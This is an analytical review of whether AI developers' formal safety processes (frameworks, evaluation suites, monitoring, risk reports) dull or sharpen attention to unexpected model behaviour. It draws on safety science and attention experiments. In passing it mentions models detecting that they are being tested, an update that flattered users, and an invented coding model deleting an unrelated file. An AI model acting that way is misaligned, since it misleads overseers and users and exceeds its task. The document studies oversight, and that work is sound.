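# Does Formal Safety Process Make AI Developers Less Likely to Notice Unexpected Model Behavior?

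## The question and the safety process it concerns

AI developers test their models before and after release, and the largest developers now do so under written rules. These rules, together with the tests, reviews and sign-offs that go with them, make up a developer's formal safety process, which is meant to find dangerous behavior before the public does. Its effect is uncertain when the dangerous behavior is of a kind nobody thought to test for. An anomaly is model behavior that its developers did not expect, whether or not it proves harmful. A formal process might help staff notice anomalies, because it requires them to run the model many times, keep the results and explain them to colleagues. It might also make them less likely to notice anomalies, because people with a long list of required tests and a deadline may not look at anything else.

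No known study measures how formal safety process inside an AI company affects whether developers notice unexpected model behavior. Most of the evidence comes from other fields or from developers' disclosures about model behavior that surprised them. How well it applies depends on what the safety process at AI companies looks like.

### The parts of the process

A safety framework governs the formal safety process. It is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and nine made commitments on when and how often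 to test. The threats the frameworks most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Most of the daily work goes into the evaluation suite, the fixed set of tests that staff run on each model, usually with automatic scoring. Developers also do red teaming, in which people or automated systems deliberately attack the model to get past its safeguards. Red teaming usually has a target too, so it is less open-ended than it sounds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example from October 2026, when the company, which makes the Claude models, finished an automated red-teaming system meant to match or beat everything that outside participants in its bug bounties could find. The system and the participants were both looking for ways around the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons.

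Monitoring covers the model in use, including use by the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed-off computing environments during research, close monitoring once employees start working with a model, and protection against misuse after public release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Monitoring relies on transcripts, each of which is the stored record of what a model wrote and did during one run. There are too many for people to read, so other AI models do much of the reading.

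Developers then report the results in a system card, which accompanies a model's release and describes how they tested it. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The release decision comes last. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and decide on any development or release plans that depend on it. Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of its framework's thresholds only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders have a growing role in the process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four research groups, including METR, would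 work inside the company to assess its models and monitoring. Anthropic's policy also allows the company to pause in cases that the policy does not cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

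### What the frameworks provide for the unforeseen

Of the three leading developers, Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. In October 2024 it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case, an argument with evidence that a model is still well short of a threshold. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason: "Predefined tests may miss emerging risks". The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on December 2. It requires Anthropic to explain in each Risk Report how the writers chose which threats to assess. The writers' colleagues then comment on the draft, looking for "analytical gaps" among other things, and at least 200 employees can read the unredacted final version.

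The same policy includes a plan that comes close to a general watch over development. For the stage at which models could automate AI research, Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". These problems include "concerning behavior by insiders", which covers AI systems as well as staff. Other provisions are narrower. An outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy, and that check will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." The policy also protects staff who report possible noncompliance, but a strange transcript is not a rule violation, so an employee might not think to report it through that channel. Anthropic may well have other channels for reporting unexpected behavior.

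Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, derives its "Critical Capability Levels" from "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. This version adds a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for significant but less than severe harm. If the assessment puts a model below every level, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable for further development and release. This is reasonable as long as the levels cover the dangers that matter. An anomaly that fits none of them does not change the model's status under the framework, though Google's other responsibility practices might catch it.

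The framework makes some provision for what it leaves out. Google DeepMind commits to keep assessing whether there are further domains of severe risk, to learn from monitoring after release, and to review the framework at least once a year. One of the new levels applies when a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This makes the limits of the developer's own knowledge a reason to act, which few thresholds do. The framework is less clear about who acts and how. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin, and the section is a single paragraph that refers to "escalation procedures" without describing any.

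OpenAI's position is harder to describe because its rules are changing. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is tracked only if it meets five criteria, which The Decoder gave as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. "Measurable" matters here because it keeps a danger that nobody can yet measure off the list. OpenAI has a second list, the Research Categories, for threats it understands less well and for which it is still developing tests. A suspected danger can go on this list, but somebody has to suspect it first. In August 2026 Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing version when it rated a model Critical, the highest level, for the first time.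 OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties in Europe and elsewhere and does not replace the *Preparedness Framework*.

### The chance of having missed something

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a criticism that bears directly on all three texts. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves. They argue that a risk management framework should estimate the chance that the developer fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that it anticipates the capability but fails to detect it, the chance that it cannot provide adequate safeguards, and the risk that remains after all of these. In their reading, the published frameworks almost never try to make these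 estimates.

Collman and colleagues argue that when a model fails a test of some dangerous skill, the result is only a lower bound on its ability, because better prompting or further training may draw out more. A developer who treats the result as an upper bound is assuming that there are no false negatives. To show how often this happens, they restored the missing qualifiers in the companies' sentences, so that models which "pose risks" became models which the developer assesses to pose risks. They make the same complaint about lists of threats. Defending completely against every risk on a list doesn't show that a developer is safe from risks that aren't on it, and mature industries assume that they have probably missed something. Their example is the petroleum industry, which separates "known" risks, which have a formal record and a plan or a manager's signature, from "unknown" ones. It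 investigates accidents and near misses partly to turn unknown risks into known ones.

The critics also believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence. A reader can reject that and still accept the point about false negatives, which would hold for any test. The criticism is based on public documents and does not establish that people at these companies are inattentive. A developer could leave the probability of a miss unstated while its staff look very hard. Still, stating that probability and looking carefully are probably connected. A team that had to write down, say, a one-in-five chance that its tests had missed something would find it harder to assume that a pass meant nothing was wrong. It would also need a way to estimate that chance, and the obvious way is to plant known faults and count how many the reviewers find.

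Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all replaced the policies that Collman and colleagues reviewed, which dated from March 2025, February 2025 and December 2023 respectively. Anthropic has gone furthest in answering the criticism. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the new Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy calls for an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, which is the fourth of the MIRI questions, but not for a probability that the company has failed to anticipate or detect a danger. The reports do address that possibility. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues under separate headings that undetected severe misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely" and that "Threat modeling is sufficient". It also lists ways in which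 the assessment could be wrong, such as models detecting that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Collman and colleagues asked for this kind of graded judgment about unseen dangers, but they wanted it in numbers.

The August report also describes a safety gap that Anthropic had missed. The company had run 133 million conversations between its models and paid contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the gap went unnoticed for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's explanation that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap made real-world harm more probable. But it raised its assessment of February's risk from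 "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic thus treated one oversight as evidence about how many others there might be, which is the kind of reasoning the MIRI authors found missing.

Google DeepMind's answer is more partial. Version 3.1 keeps the phrase about foreseeable paths that Collman and colleagues singled out. It does allow for imperfect detection, with "alert thresholds" meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level and a section on the risk that remains after safeguards. Yet its central rule still treats a test result as a fact about the model. The rule applies when the assessment "indicates" that a model has reached no critical level, which is the careful wording the critics wanted, but the same sentence justifies acceptance on the ground that the model "should not possess"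 the dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Research Categories partly address the question of what it has failed to anticipate, and a fair verdict has to wait for the rewritten framework.

### From an anomaly to a decision

"Noticing" covers several steps, and formal safety process can affect each one differently. An anomaly must be recorded, looked at, recognized as odd, reported, and acted on, and it can get lost at any of these steps. In an invented example, a developer tests a new coding model on 2,000 repair tasks. In six runs, the model fixes the program and then deletes an unrelated file. The automatic score depends only on whether the repaired program works, so all six runs pass.

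If the developer saves only scores, it has no record of the deletions. If it also saves transcripts, somebody still has to open one of the six, or a monitoring model has to flag it. An engineer who opens one may assume the model was tidying up. Even if the deletion strikes her as odd, she may not mention it, because the run passed and the release is on Thursday. If she does report it, a manager may file her message without acting on it.

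Formal safety process can help at some steps and hinder at others. A rule that all transcripts must be stored ensures that the behavior is recorded. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run 2,000 tasks, but it also removes the everyday reason to open a transcript. A written list of known faults will help a tired reader spot those faults, but it may also make her overlook the deleted file. A reporting form makes it easier to speak up, unless it only has boxes for dangers the framework already names. The release review puts her report before someone who can delay the release, but who also has a page of passed tests to weigh against it. Two of these effects recur throughout the evidence. One is displacement, where required checks use up time and attention that would have gone to open-ended looking. The other is reassurance, where passed checks lead people to give odd signs less weight than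 they deserve.

Because the steps form a chain, the chance that an anomaly leads to action is the product of five chances, each conditional on the step before:

P(acted on) = P(recorded) × P(looked at) × P(recognized) × P(reported) × P(action taken)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chances for the five steps without a storage rule are 50%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 50%. Their product is 2%. A rule that every transcript must be stored raises the first figure to 100%. If the volume of stored transcripts and the related paperwork cut the second figure from 20% to 5%, the product falls to 1%, so the developer has better records but notices half as much. If the second figure falls only to 15%, the product rises to 3% and the rule is a clear gain. Even a solid finding about one step therefore cannot settle the question for the whole chain.

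### What to compare with what

The relevant comparison holds staff and deadlines fixed and varies the amount of process or its design. A developer with heavy process would notice less than an imagined group of unhurried experts who read transcripts all day, but that result would mean little, because removing required tests does not by itself give anyone the time or the wish to look around. The developer might use the hours to ship the model sooner. Comparing companies does not isolate the effect of process either, because a developer with a long framework also tends to have more safety staff, more capable models and more outside scrutiny, any of which could change how many anomalies it finds.

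Anthropic's first policy required a comprehensive assessment at least every three months. According to the changelog of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, this schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and improving methodologies", and in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic also disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late under the old rule, and said the delay had improved the evaluations. The people who ran the process were thus reporting that it had displaced other safety work. However, Anthropic changed much else in the same revision and published no count of surprises before and after. The work displaced was more thorough testing, which doesn't necessarily include looking for behavior that no test covered. The revision does show that a developer can keep an assessment requirement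 while changing its design.

Even a clean comparison would require care in choosing what to count. If reports of odd behavior double after a change in process, staff may have become more alert, or the newer model may behave more oddly. The number of reports alone can't show which, because nobody knows how many anomalies there were to find.

A missed anomaly is weak evidence that process dulled anyone's attention. Often the cause is only a coverage gap, meaning that no test or review examined the behavior and the same people would have missed it with no process at all. Another test will usually fix a coverage gap, but it may make dulled attention worse. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether someone was in a position to see the behavior and would have taken it seriously if not for the process. Some cases seem to involve both, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew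 after it turned out to flatter users. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were a failure of safeguards rather than strange model behavior, but the same question applies. By the company's account, they were a coverage gap, since its assessors had never counted those platforms as a source of risk. But that explanation covers only the people who wrote the assessment. It leaves open whether, in eleven months, anyone who worked with the platforms saw that the filters were off and assumed that a review had approved it.

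## Theories of how written process changes what people notice

For half a century, sociologists and safety researchers have described how people in organizations mistakenly trust that some review has already dealt with a problem. Several argue that written process makes this mistake more likely, while others argue that it lets people catch problems early. Most of these works rely on cases and interviews, and few test their claims. Still, each implies a series of causes and effects, and evidence can confirm or refute particular steps.

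### Formal structure and actual work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many of their offices, policies and procedures partly because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the mark of a responsible organization. The usual explanation was that formal structure coordinates complicated work, but researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow it. A company that adopts the expected structures gains trust and money and protects itself against charges of negligence, whether or not the structures work. Safety programs are among the paper's examples.

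General rules can fit particular work badly. A mandated curriculum, for instance, may not suit the students in the room. Enforcing such rules strictly would mainly produce a public record of where they don't fit, so managers let the work depart from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers inspect less, and data on results are no longer visible. Hospitals, they write, treat patients and try to ignore cure rates. The organization then runs on "the logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. People maintain that confidence partly by "overlooking anomalies", and because a real inspection might find problems, inspection becomes ceremonial.

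By anomalies, Meyer and Rowan meant mismatches between an organization's official structure and what goes on in it, a narrower category than odd behavior by a model. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms would count, but a coding model that deletes a stray file probably would not. Their argument suggests that an AI developer would adopt a safety framework much like its rivals' because governments and the public expect one. Staff would carry out the reviews it requires. Managers and outsiders would take a completed review as proof that somebody looked hard, and nobody would ask what the review involved.

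This chain mostly makes people at the top of the company or outside it less likely to notice problems. The engineers in Meyer and Rowan's account are "making things work out backstage" and may know exactly where the official version is wrong. Their theory therefore predicts that somebody will recognize some anomalies that never affect a decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies safety science to AI, draws a similar conclusion from the history of disasters, that people usually knew of the hazards beforehand but the organization did not act on them.

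Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be greatest where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools and research units. Customers quickly discover whether a model writes bad code, but almost nobody outside the company can tell whether a safety evaluation was good. If the theory holds, safety testing should be more decoupled than the rest of the same company. Anthropic published the filter gap and raised its own earlier risk rating because of it, which counts against a strong reading of the theory, since a company that treated inspection as ceremony would have little reason to do so. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall, and they thought shared good faith might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts.

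Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a related shift in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor cannot watch all the work, so she examines the organization's own system of controls. The organization therefore builds controls that leave a paper trail, and its staff attend to whatever the auditor will read. A clean audit then shows that a system of control exists, but the public takes it to mean that what the system controls is sound. Power still thought that audits, often very demanding ones, were necessary against fraud and waste, as he wrote in The Independent when *The Audit Explosion* came out. He objected that a narrow kind of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones.

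Risk & Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* later raised this worry by asking when the people who keep risk registers become distracted by the registers' use as evidence, so that accountability ends up "crowding out" performance. The yearly outside check of Anthropic's procedural compliance is close to the audit Power described. The outside researchers working inside OpenAI instead assess the models and the monitoring directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes pairing standard evidence requirements with professional judgment about systemic risk, so that AI audits don't turn into "gameable box-ticking". That would answer Power's objection if the auditors have time to exercise this judgment.

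### Displacement

Displacement of other work, a side effect in Power's account of auditing, is the main subject for researchers who study safety clutter. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) distinguished the safety of work from safety work. The safety of work depends on the surroundings, the tools, the people nearby and how people do the task. Safety work is everything an organization does in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, inductions and accident statistics. It can affect the safety of work, but only through several intermediate steps, and organizations often do it for other reasons: to satisfy an inspector, to show that they care, or to keep a management system running. One example Provan had come across was a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product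 from a hardware store.

Safety clutter is safety work that doesn't make operations safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2018 study by Rae and others, which found three ways clutter grows. Organizations duplicate activities, extend rules to people who don't need them (such as office staff following procedures written for field crews), and specify simple tasks in too much detail. Clutter accumulates because adding a task is easier than removing one. An accident or a worried client prompts a new requirement, but organizations rarely have occasion to ask whether an old one is still useful. Eventually the requirements take up the time that supervisors would have spent on the most dangerous work.

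Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with construction safety practitioners and observed 11 building sites. They identified 11 types of clutter and call nearly all of them conditional, meaning that a useful activity has become wasteful through its design, delivery or use. Cutting the whole activity would also lose the useful part. Anthropic's old three-month assessment schedule, which by the company's account crowded out more thorough testing, looks like conditional clutter because the assessment was worth doing, but less often.

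There is less evidence of harm than the complaints suggest. Raheemy and colleagues write that more evidence is still needed to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries. Provan and Rae say there is very little specific evidence that safety work either improves or reduces the safety of work, although they are sure that some of it helps and call the frameworks necessary.

Displacement may also work differently at an AI developer. Each form on a building site takes a foreman some minutes, whereas an extra automated test takes mostly computing time once it is running, so a developer could double its evaluation suite without doubling the burden on staff. Staff spend their hours building and debugging the tests, explaining odd scores, and writing and reviewing the reports. If displacement happens at these companies, it should depend more on the documents and deadlines than on the number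 of tests.

Provan and Rae describe another effect, concealment. A supervisor who always asks why the work departs from the requirement will keep making workers follow the requirement without finding out why they were doing it differently. Workers learn to act out compliance when someone is watching. Field staff at one company told Provan, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." Problems then go unreported even when workers have plenty of time and no illusions about safety.

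### Reassurance

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. They found it in past accidents and in everyday safety work. Their key idea is probative value, which is how much a check's result should change one's belief about whether a system is safe. A check has little probative value if its result would have been much the same with the danger present. People who complete such a check still feel surer that the system is safe, and they weigh any odd signs that appear later against that unjustified confidence.

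Kroll and colleagues recount two cases that show different parts of this. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. But the subsystem differed in the new aircraft, in ways that Boeing had not told pilots about, so the tanker's record had little bearing on it. The other case is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. It is the better example of reassurance, because overconfidence in the design led people to ignore or discount incidents as they occurred.

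Documents can have the same effect as checks. The theoretical paper *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) considers plans and risk assessments that let work begin, for example by satisfying a clause in a contract. Writing an assumption down makes it "appear more real", and finishing the document can feel like solving the problem. Managers may then manage the document instead of the risk. This can happen with a developer's risk report whenever a release depends on it, even if the analysis is good.

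In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI safety cases could become what safety engineers call "paper safety", meaning cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Their concern is that many published proposals for AI safety cases rest on the developer's failure to find problems around the time of deployment. Aircraft, they argue, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are a small part of the case. They grant that AI researchers' evaluation methods are rigorous and that nobody sets out to write a rubber stamp. They recommend a fuller process that begins before training and continues until the model is retired.

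Kroll and colleagues criticize "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" in AI, but they want senior safety roles and traceable processes, and they want "pathologically critical thinkers" to be welcomed. They also consider it a hazard when people stop following procedures that seem unnecessary. So two of the works most critical of empty process still recommend that developers do more of some kinds of process.

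Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, spent decades collecting examples of the claim that a precaution creates false security. He reports in *False Sense of Security* (2018) that people make this claim almost entirely about precautions they already dislike. California repealed a rule requiring food workers to wear gloves partly on the ground that gloves made them careless. Sandman still takes the mechanism seriously. A precaution that people know about makes them safer and also makes them feel safer, but not necessarily by the same amount. People who overestimate the protection neglect other precautions, and people who underestimate it worry more than they need to.

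People who take one precaution also tend to take others, so a developer with a long evaluation suite would be more likely to read transcripts too. But Sandman cites a 2017 study of healthcare workers with a flu-like illness, in which 45% of the vaccinated had gone to work sick, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. Vaccinated workers may differ in other ways, such as how reluctant they are to miss a shift, so the gap does not show that the vaccine made anyone careless. Whether one precaution makes others more or less likely has to be checked case by case.

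### Theories on which process sharpens attention

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) draws on studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and other organizations that run dangerous operations with few disasters. Its best-known idea is that these organizations are preoccupied with failure. Their members treat a small lapse as a possible sign that something is wrong with the whole system. They also resist simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, prepare to recover from errors, and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

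These organizations have a lot of process. Flight-deck crews drill their procedures constantly, and this is part of why they notice problems, because a small deviation stands out when everyone knows how a launch should look. Someone reports it, the crew treats the report as useful, and the procedure changes if it needs to. In one story from this research, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. Commanders diverted the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony. The rule about loose objects made the missing tool important, and the commendation showed the rest of the crew that they should speak up.

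The researchers chose organizations with good records and described their habits, but organizations that later had disasters may have had many of the same habits. A carrier crew also repeats nearly the same operation thousands of times, whereas an AI developer's staff have to learn what is normal for each new model. Weick and Sutcliffe themselves warn that a written plan can narrow attention to what its writers expected, as the dulling theorists argue.

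In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), Paul Adler and Bryan Borys tried to explain why workers resent some rules and value others. Coercive rules are meant to force compliance from people management does not trust. Enabling rules help people do their work and handle its surprises. (Hutchinson and colleagues use "enabling" differently, for documents that allow work to start.) Adler and Borys name four features that make a procedure enabling. Its users can repair it when it breaks down, they understand the reasons for it, they can see how their part fits into the whole, and they may depart from it when they judge it best.

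In the earlier invented example, an engineer came across deleted files. If her company's testing rules are enabling, she can change the scoring that week, and she knows who relies on the result. If the rules are coercive, another team controls the scoring, she has to file a formal request to change it, and an afternoon spent on work outside the test script counts against her. Both kinds of company could run the same number of tests. On this view, the amount of process matters much less than who can change it.

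The textbook *Investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety* describes a similar view, in which people at "the sharp end" devise rules from their own experience. If the people who read transcripts also wrote the evaluation suite, they could update it as they found unexpected behavior. But staff who can repair a rule can also weaken it when a deadline is close, and a safety threshold that engineers could adjust at will would be worthless as a promise to the public. Rigid rules can also help people speak up, because an employee who can point to a broken rule may be able to stop the work without first persuading her manager that it is dangerous.

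Another argument for written process is that people cannot recognize an anomaly unless they have expectations. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that new phenomena usually appear to scientists who know precisely what should happen and can tell when something has gone wrong. Writing the expectation down beforehand also helps, because people who have seen a result easily persuade themselves that they expected it. If the specification for each coding task had listed the files the model should change, a simple program could have flagged all six deletions without anybody reading a transcript.

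In a review of biases in safety management, Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011) point out that models of safety create expectations, which direct attention toward some issues and away from others. Much seems to depend on what the document describes. A description of normal behavior makes any departure from it visible, including kinds that nobody foresaw, while a list of dangers makes those dangers visible and may draw attention away from others. Safety frameworks are mostly lists of dangers. Normal behavior is much harder to describe for a general-purpose model, because people use it for almost anything, and a loose description would produce so many flags for harmless oddities that readers would stop looking at them.

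### A worked example

A short calculation with invented numbers can show which quantities determine how much harm reassurance does and how much false alarms matter.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault of a kind no test targets. Such a fault only occasionally affects evaluation scores, so the model passes the evaluation suite 90% of the time if the fault is present and 95% if it is absent. A tester who spends time with the model has a 60% chance of sensing that something is off if the fault is present and a 10% chance if it is absent.

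Bayes' rule gives the effect of each piece of evidence. In terms of odds (the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault), it reads:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | fault) / P(evidence | no fault)

The last fraction measures probative value. A fraction near 1 means the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind. The fraction is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for a pass and 0.60/0.10, or 6, for the tester's unease.

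Of 1,000 such models, 50 have the fault and 950 do not. 45 of the faulty models and about 902 of the sound ones pass the suite, so a model that has passed still has a 4.7% chance of having the fault, down from 5%. Among the models that passed, the tester feels uneasy about 27 of the faulty ones and about 90 of the sound ones. A model that passed but made her uneasy therefore has a 23% chance of having the fault (27 out of 117).

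Suppose her manager believes that the suite would catch this fault nine times out of ten. Given that belief, a pass cuts the chance of the fault to about 0.6%, and the tester's unease raises it only to about 3%. The manager has reasoned correctly from a false belief about the suite. If releasing the fault would be ten times as bad as the delay needed to look for it, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of the fault is above 10%. The manager therefore releases the model at an estimated 3%, although a delay was worthwhile at the true figure of 23%.

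A manager can reach the same bad decision by counting passed tests, because a long page of them looks like stronger evidence than a short one even when it isn't. If she treats twenty suites as independent, twenty passes seem to lower the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1.8%. But if all twenty miss the fault for the same reason, the passes after the first add nothing, and the chance is still 4.7%.

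Displacement reduces the number of warnings without making each one less reliable. Suppose that report-writing leaves the tester a quarter of her usual time, and that she has a quarter as many uneasy moments about faulty and sound models alike. Each one still means a 23% chance of the fault, so a manager should take it just as seriously. But the number of warnings about faulty models falls from 27 to about 7. Training managers to respect hunches would not bring back the other 20, and giving the tester more time would not help if her manager dismisses whatever she finds.

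If the tester had time to look and found nothing odd, that is also informative. Among the models that passed the suite and seemed normal to her, 18 have the fault and about 812 do not, so the chance that such a model has the fault is 2.2%. In this example, her finding nothing odd is much better evidence of safety than a pass from the suite.

All this depends on how often she raises false alarms. In the table, the share of faulty models that make her uneasy stays at 60%, and only the share of sound models that do so changes.

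| Unease when there is no fault | Chance of a fault, given a pass and unease | Investigations per fault found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 23% | about 4 |
| 20% | 13% | about 8 |
| 30% | 9% | about 11 |
| 40% | 7% | about 14 |
| 60% | 4.7% | about 21 |

If the tester's false-alarm rate is 30%, her unease no longer justifies a delay, given the costs above. At 60%, the manager learns nothing from it, because the tester is equally uneasy about every model. A manager may therefore be right to dismiss a tester's unease because of her record of false alarms, but in every row of the table, a passing test suite is a poor reason to dismiss it.

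More false alarms can be worthwhile if they come with more true ones. Suppose the developer starts thanking people for raising doubts, as the *Carl Vinson*'s commanders did, and the tester now speaks up about 90% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. She flags about 40 of the 45 faulty models that passed, up from 27, but the number of investigations rises from 117 to about 311, and the chance that a flagged model is faulty falls from 23% to 13%. Weick and Sutcliffe's advice is good if the developer can carry out the extra investigations, but it defeats its purpose if staff learn to ignore most of the reports.

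The calculation assumes that, given whether the fault is present, the tester's unease does not depend on the suite's result. This assumption could fail in two ways. If a fault is subtle enough for the suite to miss, the tester may miss it too. Or she may know that the suite passed, feel reassured, and dismiss her doubts before any manager hears of them.

The larger uncertainty is whether any tester's hunches are as good as 60% against 10%. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander observe that safety analysts gain confidence from consulting experts, consulting several of them and using formal methods to combine their views, and they question when expert judgments are valid. A hunch that nobody has checked against outcomes could have as little probative value as the suite. A developer could find out how good its testers' hunches are by having them write down their doubts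 before release and later checking which ones proved correct.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

A missed anomaly fits almost every theory here, so the useful observations are about where and when anomalies get lost.

For any anomaly that a developer missed, investigators can ask who knew what. If nobody opened the transcript because required reports took up the week, that supports the clutter researchers. If someone opened it, saw something odd and let it go because the model had passed, the explanation is reassurance. If the engineers all knew but the release reviewers did not, Meyer and Rowan's account fits best. Interviews after the fact are weak evidence because people forget or excuse themselves, but messages and access logs would record some of the answers.

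Researchers could measure reassurance directly by showing reviewers the same odd transcript and telling only half of them that the model had passed its test suite. Those reviewers should be somewhat less concerned, and Bayes' rule gives how much less if we know how strong the evidence from a pass is. In the invented example, their concern should barely fall, so a large drop would indicate reassurance. If concern didn't drop, or if people who had just seen the test results read more carefully, that would be evidence against reassurance.

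Displacement theorists predict that if a developer removes a low-value requirement and keeps staff and deadlines the same, people will spend at least some of the freed time looking at the model and will catch more planted faults. Their opponents dispute this. Displacement was not the problem if people use the time to ship sooner, or if they catch fewer faults because the requirement had been getting them to open transcripts.

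If the argument from written expectations is right, reviewers who first write down how a model should behave ought to find more anomalies of every kind, including kinds they never thought of. If a document mainly narrows attention, its readers will find more of the faults it lists but fewer others. A study that counts only the listed faults would miss this difference and make any checklist look effective.

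If a developer's rules are enabling in Adler and Borys's sense, staff who find an odd behavior should be able to add a test for it within days, and a fair share of the test suite should have come from such findings. If the rules are coercive, staff log the behavior as an exception and the suite doesn't change. Developers could test this by counting how many of their tests came from unexpected behavior, using their own records. Comparing teams within one company would avoid many of the problems with comparing companies.

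## Experiments on directed attention, checklists and scripted tests

Most of these theories assume that people with an assigned task overlook other things in front of them. Psychologists can test this quickly by introducing something unexpected and counting how many people miss it. AI developers can't make the same count for a new model because they don't know in advance what unexpected behavior there is to notice.

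### Surprises in plain view

*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports the best-known of these experiments. Viewers watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black, and counted one team's passes. Some kept one total, while others counted bounce and aerial passes separately. About 45 seconds in, a woman in a gorilla suit or a woman with an open umbrella walked through the game for five seconds. Half the videos were ordinary footage, and the other half overlaid the players and the intruder as partly transparent images, as earlier experiments had done. Across all 16 conditions, 46% of the 192 viewers missed the intruder. In the psychologist Ulric Neisser's earlier version, viewers with nothing to count always noticed the umbrella woman.

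Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. A harder counting task made it worse overall, with 64% of viewers noticing the intruder during the easy count and 45% during the hard one. But most of that difference came from the transparent videos. In the ordinary footage the figures were 71% and 62%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Viewers who saw the intruder counted about as accurately as those who didn't.

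Viewers were also more likely to notice the gorilla when it resembled what they were watching for. The gorilla was black, and 58% of the people following the black team saw it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. By analogy, a reader who checks transcripts for damage to files would probably catch an unrelated deletion, but might miss that the model had started flattering its users.

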